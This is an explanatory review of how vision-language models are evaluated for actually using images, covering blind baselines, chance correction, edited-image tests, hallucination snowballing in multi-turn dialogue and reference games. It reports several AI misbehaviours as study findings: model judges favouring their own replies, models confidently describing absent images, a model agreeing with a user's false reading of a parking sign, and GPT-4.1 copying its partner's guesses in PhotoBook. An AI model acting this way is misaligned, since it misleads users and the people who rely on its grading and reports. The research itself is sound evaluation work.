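Judges differ so much that the choice of model matters more than most of the repairs. When the image was missing or wrong, Gemini 3 Pro lowered its grades almost as far as possible, while GPT-5.1 hardly changed its grades. A developer can run the same test before trusting a judge. Choosing a judge that isn't related to the agents being graded also helps, because Lee and colleagues found that models tend to give their own replies higher grades.

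Giving the judge both the image and a reference answer would probably limit how much an agent's explanation affects the verdict, since arguing that an object is blue cannot change a reference answer in which it is red. Cai and colleagues didn't test this, and it would help only with facts in the reference.

Developers can also use planted errors to correct a judge's verdicts, as they can with human raters. The correction divides by the difference between the shares of false and true replies that the judge rejects, so it works well only if the judge rejects false replies much more often than true ones. With plain justifications, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 68% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones, a difference of 57 points. GPT-5.4 mini rejected 13.5% and 4.8%, a difference of 8.7 points. The correction would multiply any sampling error in the share of rejected replies by more than eleven for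 GPT-5.4 mini, compared with less than two for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

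## How can a test show that a reply depends on the picture?

Even a perfect judge can tell only whether a reply is true, not whether it depends on the picture. To test that, a researcher keeps the question and the dialogue history fixed, changes the picture, and checks whether the reply changes as it should.

Take the woman standing at the kitchen counter again, and the question "is she standing?"

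| Change | Good response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the picture | says there is no image | whether the question can be answered without sight |
| Show a black rectangle | says nothing is visible | the same, but with an image in the input as usual |
| Show a beach instead | says there is no woman | whether the agent notices an image that doesn't fit |
| Show another kitchen, with a woman sitting | "no" | whether the reply depends on this image or only on its type |
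| Edit the picture so that she sits | "no" | whether the reply depends on her posture |
| Repaint the kitchen | still "yes" | whether the reply ignores irrelevant changes |
| Vary the wording or layout slightly | right every time | whether success depended on one lucky version |

Editing one detail of the picture is the most informative of these tests, because little else can explain a change in the reply. It still needs a control, since an agent might react to traces of the editing. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) recolored objects in the part of the picture that a counting question was about. As a control, it recolored an object elsewhere, which left the correct count the same.

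### Answering without the image

Removal is the cheapest test. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos, and didn't mention that anything was missing. Their mirage score is

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}}$$

The four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

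The models' replies rarely mentioned that there was no image. On 200 further questions about images that didn't exist, the models described the image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate of such descriptions to between 90% and 100% for most models.

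The wording of a blind test also affects its result. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the questions from one benchmark without the images. In 23 of the 30 subjects, it did worse when they told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when they gave it only the question. They suspect that a model exploits hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had an image. The instruction to guess might also just make the model work through the questions less thoroughly. In either case, a blind baseline that asks for guesses can underestimate how well a model can answer from the questions alone.

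### Why the chance level matters

The mirage score counts lucky guesses as answers that don't need the image. Suppose a model gets 40% of four-option questions right without the image and 60% with it, for a mirage score of 40/60, or 67%. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model is 15 points above chance without the image and 35 points above with it. It keeps only 43% of its advantage over guessing when the image is removed. A model that could only guess without the image, but still got 60% with it, would have a mirage score of 25/60, or 42%.

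*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance level $c$ from both accuracies:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

A small model's raw ratios on two benchmarks were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction they were 0.27 and 0.66, so one benchmark depended on the image far more than the other.

The same correction lowers the figures in *Mirage*. For three benchmarks, the table uses the number of options per question that Asadi and colleagues give, which is four in MMMU-Pro and five in the other two.

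| Benchmark and model | With image | Without image | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

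Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. These counts contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, where adding the images contributed more than the model achieved without them. Even so, a quarter to a half of the advantage over guessing is a large share to keep without the images.

The chance level $c$ is above zero even in a conversation, which has no list of options. An agent that always says "no" gets slightly more than half of VisDial's yes-or-no questions right, so $c$ should be at least the score of the best fixed answer.

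Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in each of the three benchmarks. It also removes many good questions that a model happened to guess correctly. If three models guessed independently on a five-option question, at least one would be right $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the time.

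Every model's blind answer to the remaining questions is wrong, so a model that repeats its blind answer after seeing the image will always fail. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4%, below chance, on the cleaned MicroVQA with the images. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned sets only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

### Video questions that need no video

Removing the video barely lowered the CIDEr scores of AVSD agents, but that could have been due to the metric. Multiple-choice benchmarks rule out this explanation because the wording of a reply doesn't affect the score. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models only the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks. The table shows five of the models. GPT-OSS-120B is a language model that cannot take images or video.

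| Model, without video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.0% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2% | 29.8% | 48.6% |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, all 17 models beat random choice by more than 20 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough to answer about half of the questions, but this figure again includes lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share $k$ of four-option questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. Under this assumption, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 58.2% on VideoMME means it answered 44% of the questions without guessing, and GPT-5's 48.2% means it answered 31%.

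A model can answer some questions without seeing the picture because the question contains the answer. If the question says that a cookie has been decorated, the model can infer that it "becomes more colorful". Other questions need only general knowledge, such as that a person climbing down a cliff relies on a rope. Some have only one sensible answer, such as pouring cooking oil into the wok rather than onto the floor. A model can also guess correctly by imagining a typical video, as when it says that a cat is grooming itself.

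Refusals can hide how many questions a model can answer without the video. The VideoMME paper reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video, and took this as evidence that the questions required it. Zhang and colleagues found that the model had often refused to answer. With a prompt that ruled out refusals, it scored 41.4%. An agent that has no video is right to refuse, but counting refusals as wrong answers makes a benchmark seem to depend on the video more than it does. A score well below chance without the video is a warning sign that refusals were counted this way.

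### Why training may not reward looking

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to how models learn. Training lowers a loss that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. The lowest average loss a model can reach is $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the question and image are known. A model that ignores the image can get down to $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

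$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

which is the information that the image adds to the question. If half the women in the training pictures are standing, ignoring the image costs up to 0.69 per question about posture. If 90% are standing it costs at most 0.33, and if 99% are, at most 0.06. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains by looking. (Lo's explanation of why CLIP confuses which color belongs to which object has the same form.)

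Training data also contain hardly any questions with a missing or wrong image, so the model doesn't learn to decline to answer them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it instead answers as if it had been given the image that the question makes most likely.

They define a model's grounding as the average difference between its answers to the same question about two images:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, V)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q, V')\big)\right]$$

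$V'$ is a second image drawn independently for the same question, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If an agent gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the woman stands and 0.1 when she sits, the divergence for that pair is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9}$, or 1.76. An agent that reverses these two probabilities gets the same value, so $G$ measures how much the answer depends on the image, not whether it is correct. $G$ would also rise if the color of the kitchen affected the answer.

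As a simpler measure, Ahmed and colleagues recorded how often a model answered as if a black or wrong image supported the question. They then trained models to decline in such cases. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image shown | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle, answered anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another field, answered anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
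| Wrong image from the same field, answered anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image, wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

After training, the model still had the most trouble detecting a wrong image from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A test that only blanks the image or swaps it for an obviously unrelated one would therefore make the model seem to rely on the picture's details much more than it does. The training also made the model refuse more questions it should have answered.

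Further training only on questions paired with the right images raised the share of unsupported answers from 45% to 96%. This seems to support their account of training, but much of the increase may come from learning to give short answers, because instructing the model to answer directly, without the further training, raised the share to 90%.

### Could answer blind, or did answer blind?

If an agent says that a banana is yellow both with and without the photograph, it may still have used the photograph when it had it. Success without the image shows only that the question can be answered without it, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that the agent ignores an image it has.

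Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside two open models for a difference between mirage-like replies and others. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer without the image and the word counts of the two replies had a cosine similarity above 0.7. They labelled it not mirage-like if the model, without the image, said it couldn't answer. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activity while it had the image.

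On radiology questions, with training examples matched for content, the probes were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier that used only the text of the reply. Probes that used the difference in activity with and without the image reached 97% and 96%. These higher figures are less impressive than they look, because the label depends on what the model said without the image, and the model's activity in that run probably shows whether it was declining to answer.

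Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that models sometimes answer from the text alone and sometimes form a false internal image. The labels can't distinguish a reply based on a guess from one based on a correct observation that happens to match the guess.

Editing a detail in the picture can show whether the reply depends on it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed a familiar count, such as the number of legs on an animal. Qwen-3B, a small model, answered 138 questions correctly for the normal images but only 6 for the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it kept its old answer, so the relevant detail didn't affect its reply even though the model had the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object that a yes-or-no question was about with a different one, and six open models still answered "yes" between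 27% and 63% of the time.

### Accepting the truth and a falsehood together

The converse experiment keeps the picture and changes the claim. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, collected 9,990 images from the Middle East and North Africa, each with one true statement and two plausible false ones. One picture shows a traditional khanjar, a curved dagger, and the false statements call it a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. Models judged each statement separately. The counterfactual hallucination rate is the share of images for which a model accepts at least one falsehood, among those for which it accepted the truth:

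$$\text{CFHR} = \frac{\text{Acc}(\text{true statement}) - \text{Acc}(\text{all three})}{\text{Acc}(\text{true statement})}$$

| Model | True accepted, English | CFHR, English | True accepted, Arabic dialects | CFHR, Arabic dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93% | 10% | 88% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94% | 19% | 93% | 32% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 94% | 12% | 71% | 15% |
| AIN | 93% | 14% | 97% | 79% |

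AIN, an Arabic-focused model, accepted 97% of the true statements in dialect, which would have looked excellent in a test without false statements. But it seems to have answered "true" to most statements, whether or not they were true. For comparison, a model that flipped a coin for each statement would have a CFHR of 75%. A low CFHR can also mislead, because a model that rejects almost every statement rarely accepts a false one. Fanar-Oryx shows some of this tendency in dialect.

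Mousi and colleagues also found that AIN's rate in dialect fell to 43% when it had to justify each answer after giving it, while Fanar-Oryx's rose to 39% when it had to reason first. The lowest rates in the table may partly reflect faulty labels. GPT-4.1 wrote the statements, people checked only 15% of the dataset, and pairs of annotators agreed on correctness about 78% of the time.

### How well do current models see?

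Most of the models above are small or a generation old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the latest ones on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, which differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest measure is the chance that a model is right on all of four attempts at each of the four variants, 16 answers in total.

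| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Some drop is inevitable. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly, it would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors cluster on a few questions, which variants help find. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

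Perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Two model judges agreed closely on that share, though it depends on the mix of questions. Kelly and colleagues had chosen only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so these error rates don't describe everyday use. More reasoning helped little with vision. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

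Many of the errors suggest that the models' replies did depend on the picture. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. An agent can use the picture and still misread it, and with current models this may be more common than ignoring the picture.

### Pairs of pictures in free conversation

A test can prevent a model from succeeding without the image by asking each question about two pictures that have different correct answers. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) did this with two-option questions. Without the images, both requests in a pair are identical, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same request gets exactly one right, for an accuracy of 50%. With the images, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored about 30 points above this level, but LLaVA scored less than 4 points above it.

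The dialogue history has to be true of both pictures, or the test partly measures how the agent handles a misleading history. For example, if the earlier answers say only that a woman is in the kitchen holding an umbrella, a researcher can show one picture with a red umbrella and one with a blue umbrella, and ask each time what color the umbrella is. People or a model judge can check whether both replies are right.

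Could an overlap metric do this instead? Comparing the two replies with each other would not work. "The woman is holding a red umbrella" and "the woman is holding a blue umbrella" share six of seven words, so a correct change looks like almost no change. A harmless rewording would look like a large one. (Ben-Levi and colleagues partly avoid this by also requiring the same answer.)

A better test compares each reply with both reference answers and counts the reply as right if it is closer to the answer for its own picture. The references should have the same wording except for the fact being tested. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for replies about the red umbrella, using the two sentences above as references.

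| Reply to the red picture | Score against "red" reference | Score against "blue" reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the woman is holding a blue umbrella" | 0.86 | 1.00 | correctly rejected |
| "she has a red one" | 0.33 | 0.17 | correctly accepted |
| "it's red" | 0.22 | 0 | correctly accepted |
| "it's crimson" | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| "it isn't blue" | 0 | 0.20 | wrongly rejected |

With only one reference, the false reply scored far above the true ones. In this test it fails, because copying the references' phrasing raises its score against both of them, and the comparison depends only on the color. An agent that gives the same reply to both pictures can never get the pair right under any metric, because that reply can be closer to only one of the two references. An agent that chooses its replies at random without seeing the pictures gets both right at most a quarter of the time.

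The choice of metric still matters. Unsmoothed BLEU-4 would give "she has a red one" zero against both references, while METEOR might count "crimson" as a match for "red" if its synonym list links the two. Denials remain a problem for all the metrics, as do replies such as "red or blue", which favor neither reference. People would need to check a sample of the results. None of the studies above has tested this kind of score on real conversations. The pairs also take work to make, and each pair tests only the detail that differs between its pictures.

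## What do tests of whole conversations add?

A test that changes the picture works best when the dialogue history is true. In real use, much of the history consists of the agent's own earlier replies, some of which may be false.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman walking down a dry street with a closed umbrella. A user who can't see it asks what she is holding, and the agent replies, "She's holding up an open umbrella". The user then asks whether it is raining, and the agent replies, "Yes, that's why she has her umbrella up". When the user asks about the pavement, the agent replies, "It's wet, so it may be slippery".

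Each reply is fluent, answers the question and agrees with the one before, but all three are wrong. Someone who scores the replies separately will count three errors but won't know whether the agent misread the picture three times or misread it once and based its later replies on the first.

Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* that in a live conversation an agent's error becomes part of its own history, so the agent has to be able to correct itself. Fixed conversations hide this problem because the history in datasets like VisDial contains the human answers. Overlap metrics are also hard to apply to live conversations, since the next question depends on the last reply and nobody can write all the reference answers in advance.

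### One false description

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured how much a false statement in a conversation affects a model's next answer. Their test, MMHalSnowball, has 4,973 questions about photographs. For each question, ChatGPT wrote a wrong answer and a detailed description of the picture that implied that answer. The researchers put the description into the conversation history as if the model being tested had written it, then asked that model the question with the picture still available.

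The flip rate shows how often this changes a right answer into the planted wrong one:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{questions right without history, but now given the planted answer}}{\text{questions right without history}}$$

Zhong and colleagues used a true description and an exchange unrelated to the picture's content as controls. The middle columns of the table show accuracy.

| Model | No history | True description | Unrelated exchange | False description | Flip rate |
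|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71% | 89% | 65% | 15% | 78% |
| CogVLM | 75% | 93% | 75% | 3% | 93% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 78% | 88% | 75% | 20% | 72% |
| GPT-4V | 60% | – | – | 52% | 23% |

The unrelated exchange did little harm, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the collapse. True descriptions raised accuracy because they contained the answer, much as the human captions helped text-only agents on AVSD. A model that answered only from the description would score 100% with a true one and 0% with a false one, and CogVLM's scores were close to those.

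GPT-4V did much better, and in some replies it corrected the earlier description. Its score fell by eight points, but the real drop may be larger because the model refused to answer about 12% of the questions when there was no history.

The scoring was crude because a reply counted as giving an answer if it contained that answer's words, so "it isn't blue" would count as "blue". Zhong and colleagues limited this problem by telling the models to answer with a single word or phrase.

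Planted descriptions could also mislead a model more than its own mistakes would. But in a smaller trial, Zhong and colleagues used false statements that GPT-4V and two open models had made themselves. The models then repeated the false statement on more than 59% of the questions they could answer correctly when asked separately. *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning* (2024) also reports a large drop in accuracy after misleading dialogue, and attributes it mainly to models favoring the earlier dialogue over the image.

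The flip rate measures how vulnerable a model is to earlier false statements, not how often its conversations go wrong. If an agent makes a relevant false statement in 5% of conversations, a flip rate of 78% means that about 4% of the later answers it would otherwise get right would be wrong. With a flip rate of 23%, about 1% would be wrong.

### Six questions in a row

In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed errors over longer conversations. They built 4,992 conversations of six questions each and tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. They used a language model to break each picture's content into single facts, then changed a fact, for example by replacing "cheetah" with "leopard" or "red" with "orange".

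The first two questions are about things in the picture, such as an object and its color. The third contains a false premise, for example by asking why an animal that isn't there is running. The fourth refers back to the premise with a word like "it", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from the premise. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again.

If $A_1$ and $A_5$ are a model's accuracy on the first and fifth questions, the visual fading ratio is

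$$\text{VFR} = \frac{A_1 - A_5}{A_1}$$

GPT-5's score fell from 67.95% to 49.35%, a relative drop of 27%. A second measure is the share of conversations in which the model answers the third, fourth and fifth questions correctly.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 3 | Question 5 | Question 6 | VFR | Questions 3 to 5 all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61% | 2% | 0.5% | 33% | 99% | 0% |
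| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 57% | 9% | 69% | 84% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 51% | 11% | 74% | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 47% | 49% | 78% | 27% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 66% | 69% | 63% | 78% | 5% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 61% | 65% | 76% | 0% | 37% |

The models are nearly equal on the first question and far apart on the fifth, so a test of single questions would miss the main difference between them. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B usually rejected the false fact when it first came up, but was nearly always wrong two questions later.

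Errors also cluster within conversations. If GPT-5's errors on questions 3 to 5 were independent, it would get all three right only 12% of the time. It actually does so 23% of the time, which suggests that it often either rejects the false fact throughout or keeps treating it as true.

Because the models recovered on the last question, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models still had the visual information but that the misleading text suppressed it. That is plausible, although an instruction to look again also hints to the models that something was wrong.

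The ratio isn't enough to justify the name "visual fading", because the six questions differ in difficulty. Kimi K2.5 got only 37% of the second questions right, but far more of the fifth. The later questions also contain or refer to false claims by the user, so a model can fail because it agrees too readily with the user or because it trusts its own earlier replies. Jiang and colleagues found that the pattern remained when they removed one of the first two questions, but this doesn't separate the two causes.

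Jiang and colleagues rejected n-gram metrics because these miss equivalent wordings and can't tell whether a reply does what its turn requires, such as rejecting a false premise or repairing an earlier error. In an invented example of this failure, someone asks why the dog is lying by the counter when there is no dog, and the reference answer is "there is no dog lying by the counter". The false reply "the dog is lying by the counter to rest" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.59, while the true reply "I can't see a dog" gets 0.15.

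They used GPT-5 as the judge instead, and its verdicts correlated above 0.85 with those of three human experts. They told it to compare the meaning of the reply with that of a reference text. This suits questions with a planted falsehood, since the reference already identifies the error. GPT-5 was also one of the models being graded, which may have raised its score.

### Can a model use the history without believing all of it?

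An agent can't ignore the conversation history, because it needs the history to understand words like "it". In *Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to discount only the doubtful parts. They compared models given no history, a true history and a false one.

One of their tests was VisDiaHalBench, a 2024 benchmark with 5,000 conversations of five questions each. It uses edited images to test whether models stay consistent over a conversation. In the version Li and colleagues used, the model reads the first four exchanges and then answers the last question about the original image. The first three columns below show accuracy without their method, and the last shows it with their method.

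| Model | No history | True history | False history | False history, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77% | 86% | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74% | 79% | 65% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81% | 88% | 55% | 81% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76% | 88% | 36% | 83% |

False histories still mislead the newer small models, sometimes more than older ones. Qwen3-VL-8B is more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B without a history, but a false history lowers its accuracy by 26 points, compared with 8 for the older model.

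The method uses a separate vision-language network to compare each earlier answer with alternatives of the same type, such as other colors. If the alternatives fit the image better, the method reduces the model's attention to that answer. It then combines the result with a prediction based only on the image and the earlier questions.

Deleting the doubtful answers worked less well than reducing the model's attention to them. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was given false histories, its accuracy on VisDiaHalBench was almost 13 points lower with deletion. A misleading conversation can still contain useful details, which may be why three of the four newer models that Li and colleagues tested did better with a partly discounted false history than with no history.

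A second network checks the agent's conversation history, so the gain doesn't come only from the agent's own ability to interpret the image. The method's effectiveness also varies between tests. On MMHalSnowball, where the false description directly concerns the question, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 15% to 48%, still well below the 71% that the model reached with no history.

An earlier fix by Zhong and colleagues combines the model's usual prediction with the one it makes without the conversation history. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 15% to 33% on MMHalSnowball but left it at 0.5% on the fifth question of MM-Snowball. Jiang and colleagues' own fix raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B only from 3.15% to 3.5% on that question. Success on a two-turn test is therefore weak evidence of success in longer conversations where the user keeps pressing a false claim.

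### When the agent's own replies make up the history

A different team, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), let conversations develop freely in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*. Their examiner, GPT-4o, works from a scene graph of the picture's objects, attributes and relations. It invents a user with a goal, such as someone with impaired sight looking for the restroom, and chooses each question based on the earlier replies.

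Some questions are ordinary, and some follow up on an earlier reply. Others ask about something plausible that isn't in the picture, or assume it is there, as in "What is the man using to eat the cake?" when there is no man.

Human annotators had the image, its captions and the locations of its objects. They marked every part of a reply that conflicted with the image, including wrong objects, numbers, attributes, relations and written text. The table compares brief captions, conversations led by an examiner given example dialogues but no scene graph, and the full method.

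| Model and method | Sentences with an error | Errors per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, caption | 15.0% | 2.23 |
| InternVL3-8B, simpler conversation | 6.4% | 0.69 |
| InternVL3-8B, full method | 26.6% | 2.72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, caption | 18.3% | 2.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, simpler conversation | 16.6% | 1.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, full method | 38.3% | 4.82 |

With the full method, every conversation contained at least one error, but that figure is of limited use because long conversations offer more chances for error. The rates in the table account for length. The simpler conversations had lower error rates than the captions, so conversation by itself didn't make the models less accurate. The examiner's questions seem to matter more than the number of turns.

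Li and colleagues also compared models that received their own earlier replies with models that received each question alone. They automatically measured the share of objects in a reply that are missing from the picture. Without the earlier replies, this share stayed between about 21% and 25% after the opening turns. With them, it rose from 26% to between 30% and 32% in the first third of the conversation, then levelled off at around 30%.

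The conversation history therefore seems to make errors more common, but far less so than planted descriptions do. That would make sense if most earlier replies are true or irrelevant to the next question. The error rate also didn't keep growing the way the word "snowballing" might suggest.

Some errors came from the examiner, who played the user. In one case, a sign banned parking from 8 am to 2 pm, but the examiner said the hours seemed to be 7 am to 7 pm and asked Qwen3-VL-8B to double-check. The model replied that the user was right to double-check and that the sign did give the hours as 7 am to 7 pm.

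Automatic scoring of such conversations remains weak. Li and colleagues compared several automatic graders with annotators' error counts, using 50 images for each of four models. Their own grader, which compares the scene graph of the replies with that of the picture, correlated with those counts at 0.22 to 0.33. The correlations for CHAIR, which measures invented objects, ranged from −0.32 to 0.04. With 50 images, a correlation below about 0.28 could easily be chance, so the annotators' counts are much better evidence than any of the automatic scores.

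### Guessing games

Another way to evaluate a conversation, which requires no reference answers, is to give the speakers a goal and see whether they achieve it. In GuessWhat, the questioner sees a picture and asks yes-or-no questions to find out which of up to 20 objects the answerer has in mind. In GuessWhich, the questioner starts with only a caption and has to find the answerer's picture in a large set.

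Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*, compared agents that played these games and a third game without pictures. They measured quality by how closely the dialogues resembled human ones in vocabulary, repetition and choice of words. This measure of quality had a correlation of less than 0.15 with task success.

Three GuessWhat agents show that success at the game can be a poor guide to how often an agent repeats itself. One agent found the right object in 56% of games but repeated a question word for word in 97% of them. Another found it in 59% and repeated a question in 37%, while a third found it in 48% and repeated a question in 65%. People found it in 85% of games and repeated a question in fewer than 1%.

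"Quality" here means surface resemblance to human dialogue, not visual accuracy. Testoni and Bernardi assessed it partly with BLEU-4, which they used to measure how much an agent's questions overlapped with one another. Overlap metrics are better suited to this task than to checking facts because they measure repeated wording.

Success can also depend on the partner. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had people play GuessWhich with an AI answerer. Each person read a caption, asked nine questions, and then picked from a set of similar pictures until they found the right one. One version of the answerer had learned to imitate human answers. The other had trained further by playing with an AI questioner, which earlier research had found helped the two AIs identify more pictures. Over 560 games, people did about equally well with either version.

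This result is a reason not to judge an agent only by games with other agents. Two networks that train together can learn to exploit patterns in each other's outputs without necessarily making their answers more useful to a person.

### PhotoBook

PhotoBook is a 2019 game in which both players describe pictures. In each round, the players privately have three pictures each and must work out by talking which ones they share. The pictures look alike, and they return in later rounds, so players can develop short names for them.

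In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each play 50 games with a copy of itself. They stopped each game after three rounds, so two players who each labelled three pictures per round could score at most 18. Two players who labelled every picture by tossing a coin would average 9. The last column shows how much of the distance from 9 to 18 each pair covered.

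| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game | Gain over coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 67% |
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | 85% |

People scored highest and used the fewest words, spread over many short turns. They dropped details once both players knew which picture they meant, and they settled on their wording faster than the models did. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the three models, but GPT-4o-mini's dialogues were closest to human ones overall. People and GPT-4o-mini scored higher in later rounds, while GPT-4.1 and Claude got worse, possibly because their long descriptions filled the conversation history.

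Imai and colleagues compared the game scores with CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between a text and an image. High and low CLIPScores occurred at every level of success. People had the lowest CLIPScores and the highest game scores, and their CLIPScores fell from round to round. A partner may need only "the dog one again", which describes very little of the picture.

The evidence for this finding is a plot, without a correlation coefficient. In a sample that Imai and colleagues checked by hand, the procedure for extracting the models' descriptions found only about 55% of them. They also calculated a version of CLIPScore that subtracts the text's average similarity to the other pictures. This version is closer to what the game requires, but they compared only the plain version with success. The human results still show that a good description for the game can have a low CLIPScore.

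Another weakness of GPT-4.1's score is that the models often revealed their guesses in conversation, so a player could copy its partner's pattern, such as "common, different, common". In 56 of 150 sampled rounds, the correct pattern happened to be the same for both players, even if their pictures differed. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more in those rounds than in the others, out of a possible 6. The difference for people was less than 0.1 points.

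Copying therefore helped GPT-4.1 when the patterns matched, but it would often have lowered its score when they didn't, so the gap doesn't measure how much copying changed its total. When Imai and colleagues told the model not to share guesses during the conversation, the gap fell to 0.26.

### What does a win prove about sight?

If the players have no other source of information and regularly do better than chance, what they say must depend on their pictures. A game can therefore provide evidence of this dependence that a single overlap score can't. But the chance level must be set correctly. If more than half of the pictures in PhotoBook were shared, a player who couldn't see them and always answered "common" would be right more than half the time. In GuessWhich, the caption already narrows the choice, so the conversation should be judged by how much it improves on a guess made from the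 caption alone.

A win is weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose two copies of a model both mistake a crimson umbrella for a brown one. When one mentions "the woman with the brown umbrella", the other will still recognise the picture, and the pair will win despite the mistake. A human partner would be more likely to notice the mistake or choose the wrong picture.

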